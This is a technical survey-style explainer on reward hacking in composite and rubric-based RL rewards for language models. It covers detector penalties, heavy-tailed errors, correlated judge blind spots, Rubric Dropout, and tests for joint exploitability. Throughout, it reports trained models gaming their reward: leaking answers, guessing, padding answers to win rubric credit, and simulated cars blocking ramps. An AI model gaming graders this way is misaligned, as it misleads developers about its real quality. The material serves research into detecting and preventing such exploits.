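The simplest way to deal with a known exploit is to penalise it. In their Chinese experiment, Ichihara and colleagues added a 10-point penalty for text in the wrong language to the readability term. The share of non-Chinese output from the GRPO model fell from 68.7% to 1.2%, and its win rate against the untrained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. That is about as good as the 71.7% that a new algorithm, MO-GRPO, reached without any penalty, but somebody had to notice that the model was writing in the wrong language before the penalty could be added.

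Large penalties also couple terms. If one response in a group of eight loses 10 points and the others differ only slightly, the group's standard deviation is about 3.3. Under GRPO, a 0.1 difference in accuracy between two other responses then changes their advantages by only 0.03, so the policy learns little from such groups except to avoid the penalty. MO-GRPO scales accuracy separately, so the penalty still outweighs readability but doesn't shrink differences in accuracy.

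The medical question-answering study, *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, shows how much depends on the detector. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The penalty $P_{\text{answer}}$ equals the similarity between the model's reasoning and a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is", if that similarity passes a threshold. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too much before the reasoning section. A leak with a similarity of 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.35, so revealing the answer early increases the average reward only if it raises the model's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points.

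On questions like those in training, the penalties reduced the hacking rate from 23% to 5% for a Qwen model and from 11% to 6% for a Llama model. On a different set of health questions, Qwen's hacking rate also fell, from 45% to 20%, but Llama's rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Each dataset had 200 test questions, so Llama's changes may be noise.

The same detectors determine both the penalties and the measured hacking rate, so a model that learned to leak the answer in words unlike those on the list would avoid the penalty and lower its measured rate. Fifteen human raters preferred the penalized Llama model's responses, but they compared them with the untrained model's, so their preference does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training.

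## Independent errors, heavy tails and shared blind spots

A detector that misses a reworded leak is making a measurement error, and every reward term makes some. For any term or composite we can write

$$R(x,y) = R^*(x,y) + X(x,y)$$

where the error $X$ is whatever remains after subtracting the true objective. If the terms measure different parts of what the designer wants, $X$ is the weighted sum of their separate errors. Training uses only $R$, so it can raise the reward through either part. Developers often hope that independent errors will cancel out, or at least do no harm. That depends on how training selects responses and on how large the errors can get.

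### Selection and reweighting

If you roll two fair dice many times and keep only the rolls that total 10 or more, six equally likely outcomes remain: (4,6), (5,5), (6,4), (5,6), (6,5) and (6,6). Each die then averages 16/3, with a variance of 5/9. The product of the dice averages 169/6, so their covariance is $169/6 - 256/9 = -5/18$ and their correlation is −0.5. The dice are independent when rolled, but the cut-off removes every roll in which both are low, so among the kept rolls a 4 on one die guarantees a 6 on the other.

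Best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar effect. If we roll the two dice four times and keep the roll with the highest total, the correlation between the dice is −0.26. A developer who measures two reward terms on best-of-$n$ winners may therefore find a trade-off that the selection created.

The KL-regularised optimum comes from exponential reweighting, which leaves independent scores independent. The earlier result on adding up separately measured losses relied on this property. With two dice, if each extra point in the total doubles a roll's weight, the average total rises from 7 to 10.2 and the correlation between the dice stays at zero.

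Now let one die be the true value of a response and the other its error. Either method raises the average true value, but it also raises the average error. Suppose the true value $R^*$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with variances 1 and $\sigma^2$. Reweighting by $e^{R/\beta}$ then raises their averages by $1/\beta$ and $\sigma^2/\beta$. When $\sigma^2 = 4$, four-fifths of the apparent improvement is error, so training is inefficient, but the average true value still rises.

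### When errors can be extreme

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this changes if the errors have a heavy tail. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if $P(X>x)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{sx}P(X>x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $s>0$. A normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law such as $P(X>x) = x^{-3}$ has a heavy one.

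Their first result is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite average, some policy reaches any average reward you care to name at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the average, and the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

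Under a power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so the cost vanishes as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and the cost stays near $c$. Here are the figures for $c=10$:

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | Power law $x^{-3}$: average error | KL divergence | Exponential tail $e^{-x}$: average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
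| 1,000 | 1% | 1.5 → 16.5 | 0.15 | 1 → 11 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1.5 → 16.5 | 0.0003 | 1 → 11 | 10.0 |

The policies in the power-law columns do not improve the true objective. Nearly all their responses are ordinary, and if $R^*$ has a light tail, a KL divergence close to zero keeps the average $R^*$ close to its starting value.

Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimiser that keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. Even if the true value $R^*$ and the error $X$ are independent, the average true value of the kept responses returns to its original level as the threshold rises, provided the tail of $X is sufficiently heavier than that of $R^*$. If the error die very occasionally shows a million, the highest totals are the rolls where it did, and the other die averages 3.5 in those rolls, the same as with no selection.

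If the errors are independent, one heavy-tailed term is enough to make the composite's total error heavy-tailed, even if all the other terms have light tails. Let $m$ be the median of the sum of the other errors. That sum is $m$ or more at least half the time, so the total error exceeds $x$ at least half as often as the heavy-tailed term's contribution exceeds $x-m$.

For light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded true value, the theorem is much more encouraging: as the KL penalty weakens, the true objective rises without limit. Reweighting by $e^{(R^*+X)/\beta}$ changes the distribution of true values by a factor of $e^{R^*/\beta}$, just as it would if there were no error. (Strictly, the tails have to fall faster than every exponential. With a tail of exactly $e^{-x}$, the objective has no optimum once $\beta$ is 1 or less.)

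Zero covariance is not a substitute for independence here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value $R^*$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when $R^*$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. But only the mediocre responses in that range can have a positive error, so they dominate the highest rewards, and the average true value of the selected responses does not keep growing with the threshold. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it is 1, because selection favours the best of the mediocre responses.

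To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would wrongly score highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results concern the tails of the reward, so they suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments create heavy tails artificially.

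Many terms in composite rewards, such as pass/fail checks and rubric scores, are bounded and so cannot have a heavy tail. GRPO adds some protection for the other terms, because a single outlier in a group of $n$ has an advantage of at most $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 3.9 for a group of 16, however extreme its reward. But reward hacking also happens with bounded and light-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true value.

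### Correlations that training breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, because designers choose rewards that work for the behaviour they have in mind. For fine-tuning, the base policy is the reference policy. A proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. A proxy can avoid being hackable much more easily under this definition than under the one from Skalse and colleagues, which classes almost every useful reward as hackable.

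Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 49.95% of the time, a bad answer 49.95% of the time, and a third kind of response, also bad, 0.1% of the time. The reward is 1 for good answers, 0 for ordinary bad ones, and 2 for the third kind. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.992. With $\beta = 0.2$, training raises the share of good answers to 77%. With $\beta = 0.1$, nearly all responses are of the third kind, and the share of good answers falls to 2%.

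Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of damage. For single responses it has a short derivation. Let $z$ and $z^*$ be the proxy and the true objective, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let their correlation be $r>0$. Then

$$z = r z^* + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

where $e$ is an error with mean 0, variance 1 and zero covariance with $z^*$. Averaging over the new policy and rearranging gives

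$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z^*] = \frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\Big) \ge \frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}] - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policies. The error is orthogonal to the true objective under the reference policy by construction, but its average can stop being zero when the policy changes.

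The guarantee weakens quickly. If a response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the KL divergence is only 2.8, but the chi-squared divergence is about 249. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy then has to rise by more than 6.9 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. However, a chi-squared penalty catches the heavy-tailed exploit that a KL penalty misses. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 and 100 million for the two power-law policies in the table.

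Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in experiments on traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, a small grid world, and preference-based fine-tuning of a language model. Unregularised training still lowered the true reward each time. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

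In the language model experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The language model scored 16.37 on it before training and 9.16 after training on the proxy without a penalty. Training with a KL penalty gave a score of 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Both penalized scores are for the best penalty strength, and a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

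### Three judges and one blind spot

When several terms measure the same quality, it matters whether their errors are independent. Suppose three judges check each answer, the reward is 1 only if they all accept it, and each judge accepts 2% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept $0.02^3$ of wrong answers, or 8 in a million. If instead 0.5% of wrong answers share some feature that leads every judge to accept them, all three accept about 5,000 in a million.

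Ordinary agreement statistics hardly distinguish these cases. Any two judges agree on 96.1% of wrong answers if their mistakes are independent, and on 97.0% if they share the blind spot and their remaining mistakes are independent. The difference will show up much sooner in training. Each update in Xiaomi's recipe uses about 25,000 responses. If all of them were wrong, 125 would get through because of the shared blind spot, while independent mistakes would let one through every five updates.

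A single shared blind spot is enough to cause damage if the policy can produce responses that fall in it, and the damage is worst on hard prompts. Suppose the reference policy is right 1% of the time, the judges accept every right answer, and training leaves only accepted responses, in their original proportions. With independent mistakes, 0.08% of the remaining responses are wrong. With the shared blind spot, 33% are wrong, and this rises to 83% if the policy starts out right only 0.1% of the time.

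The mistake also has to be repeatable for training to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a joint bias plus noise. Noise that changes at every grading averages out, whereas a bias towards long or flattering answers adds the same bonus every time.

Averaging judges has a similar limit. If $K$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

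$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many judges there are. In the normal example with $\sigma^2=1$, half of the reward gained from one judge is real. Five judges with independent errors raise that to 83%, but five with a correlation of 0.5 raise it only to 62.5%, and infinitely many to 67%.

Researchers keep finding substantial correlations between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, so changing providers may add little independence. The first study measured agreement when both models are wrong, mainly on multiple-choice questions, while the second measured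 shared errors on preference datasets, which may explain the discrepancy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language-model judges and a different kind of judge, though it tested only two models of that kind.

### Ensembles of reward models

Early work on this problem used reward models instead of prompted judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to stand in for human preferences and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. Each ensemble had five models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Some experiments flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

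The ensembles combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never started to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it fell under the mean, which one member's large overestimate can raise by itself.

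The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 and performed much worse as a result.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models that started from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than a single reward model. Some hacks survived because every member made similar mistakes. Taking the minimum score doesn't prevent these hacks, because even the lowest-scoring member rates them too highly.

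More recent results with language-model judges are similar. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one. Their method beat each individual judge on two benchmarks by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. Leaving out those responses removes mistakes that only some judges make, but not mistakes that all of them make confidently.

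### Turning points in a composite

In most of these experiments, the true score rises at first as training raises the reward, and then falls. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that when the reward combines several component reward models, the correlation between the components significantly affects where these turning points lie.

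A short derivation shows how this can happen. Let two scores be normal under the reference policy, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Suppose the expected true value of a response is $s - s^2/4$, where $s$ is the sum of its scores. For instance, one term might reward examples and the other caveats, and readers might tire of too many extras of either kind. Training on the first term alone moves the average scores to $m$ and $\rho m$, so the average true value peaks when $m(1+\rho) = 2$. Training on both terms equally moves both average scores to $m$, so it peaks at $m = 1$.

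| Correlation between the terms | Best level of term 1 when trained alone | Best level of term 1 in the composite |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If a developer found the safe level of each term in separate runs, that level would be twice as high as it should be when the terms are uncorrelated, and four times as high when their correlation is −0.5. It would be correct only when the terms are perfectly correlated.

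Moskovitz and colleagues respond by giving each component a threshold and using Lagrange multipliers as the weights, so that training stops rewarding a component once it reaches the end of its useful range. In an adaptation with one reward model, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding the threshold by training without a KL penalty and plotting the results against a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a way to search for the thresholds within a single run, but any such search still needs a reliable measure of quality.

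### One rubric, three judges

A rubric is a composite reward with many terms, all scored by the same judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific rubrics. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the results. Some runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

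At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three stronger judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge gave about seven times as many of these false credits, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

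A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. When the three frontier judges compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The blind spot was in the rubric, so using judges from three companies couldn't remove it. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward including something, and less than 9% to criteria that require accuracy or restraint.

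The size of that reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. Under the rubric-free prompt, judges had to score a long, error-prone list below a shorter accurate answer, which penalized what the rubric encouraged. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. On a separate set of answers, they compared their judges with medical and science experts, and each judge's agreement with the experts (macro-F1) was between 79 and 81. When a criterion counted as failed only if all three judges rejected it, agreement was about 80, no better than with a single judge.

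Training can also move a policy towards responses on which judges disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) checked answers against physician-written criteria using two judges, one from the same family as the training judge and the other DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the untrained model, the same-family judge marked a criterion as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked it as unmet in 27.5% of cases. After ordinary rubric training, this rose to 44–46% across three random seeds. On the same criteria, training lowered the score by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 8.2 according to the same-family judge. Agreement between judges on the reference policy's responses can therefore be a poor guide to their agreement after training.

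### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. All responses in a GRPO group share the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

If each criterion drops out independently, this multiplies a response's average lead over its group by $1-f$, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It also adds noise with variance

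$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the response's lead on criterion $k$. Take two responses that are each ahead by 1 point in total, with weights of 1 and $f = 0.5$. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If it comes from leads of 0.1 on ten criteria, the standard deviation is 0.16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less consistent signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and a long enough run would average out much of the noise.

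They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The next table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and benchmark | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
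|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. The best scores during training were about the same with and without it, and on science the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Stopping early would have avoided more of the loss, if the developer had a better judge to determine when to stop. Each condition was run only once, and the medical score was slightly worse with 60% dropout than with none. Dropout only removes criteria, so it also cannot supply any that the rubric lacks.

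Overlapping criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, a near-copy can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, the requirement disappears in only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears in half the steps. Block Dropout scored higher with Claude than independent dropout did, on both benchmarks and at all three model sizes.

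## How orthogonality and joint exploitability are tested

Tests for joint exploits range from arithmetic on existing scores to dozens of extra training runs. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute, because a composite reward that fails them needs to be redesigned before further testing.

### Scores on the reference policy's responses

The first test takes several responses per prompt from the reference policy and scores each response on every term. For a prompt with $n$ responses, the within-prompt covariance has the unbiased estimate

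$$\hat c_x = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_{1i}-\bar R_1\big)\big(R_{2i}-\bar R_2\big)$$

The developer averages $\hat c_x$ over $m$ prompts. The standard error of the average is $s_c/\sqrt m$, where $s_c$ is the standard deviation of $\hat c_x$ across prompts.

Suppose two independent pass/fail terms are each satisfied by half of all responses. With 16 responses per prompt, the standard deviation of the sample covariance across prompts, $s_c$, is about 0.065, so 625 prompts (10,000 responses) give the average covariance a standard error of 0.0026. An average covariance of 0.01 would be detectable, but 16 responses are too few to determine the covariance's sign on any one prompt. If the covariance were +0.04 on half the prompts and −0.04 on the other half, the average would be near zero, and the only evidence of dependence would be an $s_c$ of 0.075 instead of 0.065.

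Two reward terms with zero covariance can still be nonlinearly dependent, as when one scores which side a reply takes and the other scores whether it takes a side at all. A shuffling test can detect this dependence. The developer first computes the terms' distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent. The developer then shuffles one term's scores among the responses to each prompt and recomputes the distance correlation, repeating this a thousand times. If the original value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the terms are dependent. A pair of pass/fail terms doesn't need this test, because zero covariance already implies that the two are independent.

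Third cross-moments show how the picture will change once training starts. For three terms, the quantity is

$$\kappa(R_1,R_2,R_3) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-\mu_1)(R_2-\mu_2)(R_3-\mu_3)\big]$$

and it is the rate at which natural-gradient steps on $R_3$ change the covariance of $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the third term pays when exactly one of two independent coin-flip terms does, every pair is uncorrelated but $\kappa = -1/8$. Training on the third term would therefore make the first two conflict.

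The most useful version replaces $R_3$ with a trusted measure of the true objective. Reweighting the reference policy by $e^{\eta_1R_1+\eta_2R_2}$ and expanding to second order gives

$$\Delta J^* \approx \eta_1\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R^*) + \eta_2\mathrm{Cov}(R_2,R^*) + \eta_1\eta_2\,\kappa(R_1,R_2,R^*) + \text{terms in } \eta_1^2 \text{ and } \eta_2^2$$

A run that trains on one reward term includes everything on the right-hand side that involves only that term's $\eta$. The $\kappa$ term appears only when both reward terms are trained together, so $\kappa$ can be used to estimate their interaction without any training. In the earlier example, where a response is harmful if it has both features or neither, harm has zero covariance with each feature, but its $\kappa$ with the pair is $+1/8$. A hundred graded responses would be enough to detect this, because the standard error would be about 0.0125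 if harm were unrelated to the features.

### What a sample is unlikely to contain

These tests can't detect behaviour that is missing from the sample. If an exploit appears in 1 in 100,000 responses on average, the chance that it is absent from 10,000 responses is $(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. The developer needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and even then a single example would barely change the covariance.

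Training can still find an exploit this rare. If the exploit earns one point more than every other response, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Its share of responses rises to 18% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.05$. Each update in Xiaomi's recipe samples about 25,000 responses, so the exploit would turn up about once every four updates.

A developer can also try to predict the trained policy by weighting each sampled response by $e^{R/\beta}$, but this works only when $\beta$ is large enough that training changes the policy only slightly. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, $N$ weighted responses are about as informative as $N e^{-1/\beta^2}$ unweighted ones. For $N = 10{,}000$, that is 183 when $\beta = 0.5$ and less than one when $\beta = 0.25$.

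Benchmarks for reward models have a further problem, because their responses usually come from a model other than the reference policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to remove one bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward. It constructs four reference policies for which every possible benchmark score is the same, even a score that uses the true reward. Training on the corrected reward improves one policy without adding a new bias, improves another but adds a new bias, adds a new bias to the third without improving it, and makes the fourth worse. Sampling responses from the actual reference policy avoids this result in principle, since the reweighting above then applies, but rare responses remain a problem.

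### Exchange rates

The developer can do the next check without a model, by working out how much of one term makes up for a failure on another and asking whether anyone would accept that trade.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher total.

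They then worked out how much risk each reward tolerates. Let $G$ be a trip's total reward. The break-even chance $p$ of a successful trip satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

and $p$ converts into kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

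The same calculation works for a language model, with a refusal in place of the parked car. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a helpful answer scores 1, and an answer that leaks private data scores −4. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is helpful rather than a leak, answering and refusing have the same expected score when $0 = p - 4(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.8$. The reward therefore favours answering when fewer than one answer in five leaks. Most developers would change the penalty if they saw that threshold.

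An exchange-rate check would have exposed the flaw in the plain sum of correctness and brevity before Li and colleagues trained any model, because that sum gives a higher reward to a short guess that is sometimes right than to a long answer that is always right. Qwen3-4B also collapsed into guessing with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which seem reasonable because they give the long answer a higher reward if it is at least 11 percentage points more accurate. The check examines only the objective, so it can't detect a fault in the training algorithm. If the algorithm normalises each term separately, the stated exchange rates don't apply.

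Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for terms that count the same outcome twice, as a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty do, and for outcomes that no term counts. They warn against adjusting a reward until the trained agent looks right, which all eight groups that told them about their design process had done. The resulting weights may suit only the algorithm and run length used for tuning. A designer who keeps changing weights until a composite passes these tests runs the same risk.

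### Best-of-n with human readers

Best-of-$n$ selection on the composite score previews what training will reward. With 100 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, the model writes 100,000 responses, but people read only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. If the 1-in-100,000 exploit earns the highest composite score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100 responses shows it.

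The test is good at finding compromises. In the headache example, the harmful response (a confident diagnosis without good grounds) makes up 10% of the reference policy's responses. Best-of-16 sampling selects it 9% of the time on either term alone and 81% of the time on their sum, so comparing the winners under the composite with the winners under each term would make the problem obvious.

But best-of-$n$ can also make a composite look safe when training on it will badly harm the model. In the main example of Li and colleagues' three-action model, 41% of responses are correct at the start. Best-of-16 on the plain sum raises accuracy to 95%, whereas training on that sum eventually lowers it to 10%. Selection can pick out the 5% of responses that happened to be both correct and brief. Training can only change how often the policy attempts each action, and attempting brevity earns more reward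 on average.

Best-of-$n$ selection also applies limited optimization pressure. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. Moving the policy from giving a particular response once in 100,000 samples to giving it every time requires 11.5 nats.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward test the claim with best-of-$n$ or a short GRPO run, using at least two reference policies of different lineages. They also want developers to measure features that the change was not meant to affect, including at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

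### Gradients

Unlike covariances, policy gradients account for the fact that a network's responses share weights. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two terms' gradients, $g_1\cdot g_2/(\|g_1\|\|g_2\|)$. A value near zero is weak evidence of orthogonality, because noise pushes the cosine towards zero. If the gradients come from separate batches and the noise in each has $\nu$ times the squared length of the true gradient, the measured cosine is roughly the true one divided by $1+\nu$. With $\nu = 9$, a true similarity of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.05.

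A more ambitious test compares the reward's gradient with that of the true objective. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language that a solver can process. One network serves as an Actor that writes the formal version, a Judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an Editor that repairs failures. The Actor's reward is the solver's result plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The solver checks only the formal version, so the Actor can succeed by weakening the goal.

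Let $J_A$ be the Actor's average reward and $C$ its true correctness. They define the hacking gradient at the current weights $\theta_0$, and the local hacking gain from a small step $\Delta\theta$ of length 1, as

$$g_{\text{hack}} = \nabla J_A(\theta_0) - a\,\nabla C(\theta_0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{hack}} = g_{\text{hack}}\cdot\Delta\theta$$

with $a>0$. This is the part of the reward gain that better correctness doesn't explain. The largest possible value is $\|g_{\text{hack}}\|$.

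Their theorem says that this worst case grows as $\sqrt{P}$ if the Actor is a separate model with $P$ parameters, but only as $\sqrt{h}$ if the roles share a network and the Actor has $h$ private parameters. Each role's private share is about 1.67% of their model, so sharing would make the worst case about 7.7 times smaller. The proof makes three strong assumptions:

- The hacking gradient is random and equally likely to point in any direction.
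- The Judge's and Editor's gradients between them cover every direction in the shared weights. (If they miss $k$ directions, the bound becomes $\sqrt{h+k}$.)
- Only steps that leave the Judge and Editor unchanged count.

Real training isn't restricted to such steps. A flaw in a reward probably pushes the weights in a particular direction, and if so, the parameter count is a poor guide to how exploitable the flaw is.

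A developer can still use the definition by estimating the gradient of true correctness, which requires grading a batch of responses and treating the grades as a reward. The result depends on $a$, which Zhang and colleagues require only to be positive. If the reward and correctness gradients have a positive cosine $\rho_g$, choosing $a$ to explain as much of the reward gradient as possible gives $\|g_{\text{hack}}\| = \|\nabla J_A\|\sqrt{1-\rho_g^2}$. The local hacking gain then adds only a scale to what the cosine already measures. The paper's main text doesn't report a measured value.

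All gradient tests can miss joint exploits because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so a first-order test of the composite only adds up the terms' separate effects. In the example where harm occurs only when a response has both features or neither, the gradient of harm is zero when each feature appears in half the responses, so all the gradient tests would pass.

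### Factorial training runs

A factorial experiment trains a model with each combination of terms switched on or off and scores the results on a held-out measure of the true objective. Suppose the score is 60 with neither of two terms, 62 with the first, 61 with the second, and 48 with both. The interaction is

$$48 - 62 - 61 + 60 = -15$$

Each term looks slightly helpful alone, and adding the two gains predicts 63. The composite falls 15 points short of that.

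The interaction estimate combines four results, so its standard error is twice that of a single run. If runs with different random seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, the interaction is $-15 \pm 6$ with one run per combination and $-15 \pm 3$ with four.

With five terms there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations. A half-fraction uses 16 of them, and one good choice is every combination with an odd number of terms on: the five single-term runs, the ten runs with three terms, and the full composite. This separates all ten pairwise interactions from one another and from the five main effects if interactions among three or more terms are negligible. Each pairwise interaction estimate uses all 16 results, which reduces its standard error to that of one run. But the developer must estimate 16 quantities from these 16 results (an average, five main effects and ten interactions), so measuring noise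 requires repeating some runs. An exploit that needs three terms together would show up as a false interaction between the other two.

GRPO complicates the comparison because switching one term off raises the effective weights of the rest, so part of an apparent interaction may come from normalisation. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, or normalising each term separately, avoids some of this, but the developer then has to use the same method in the final run.

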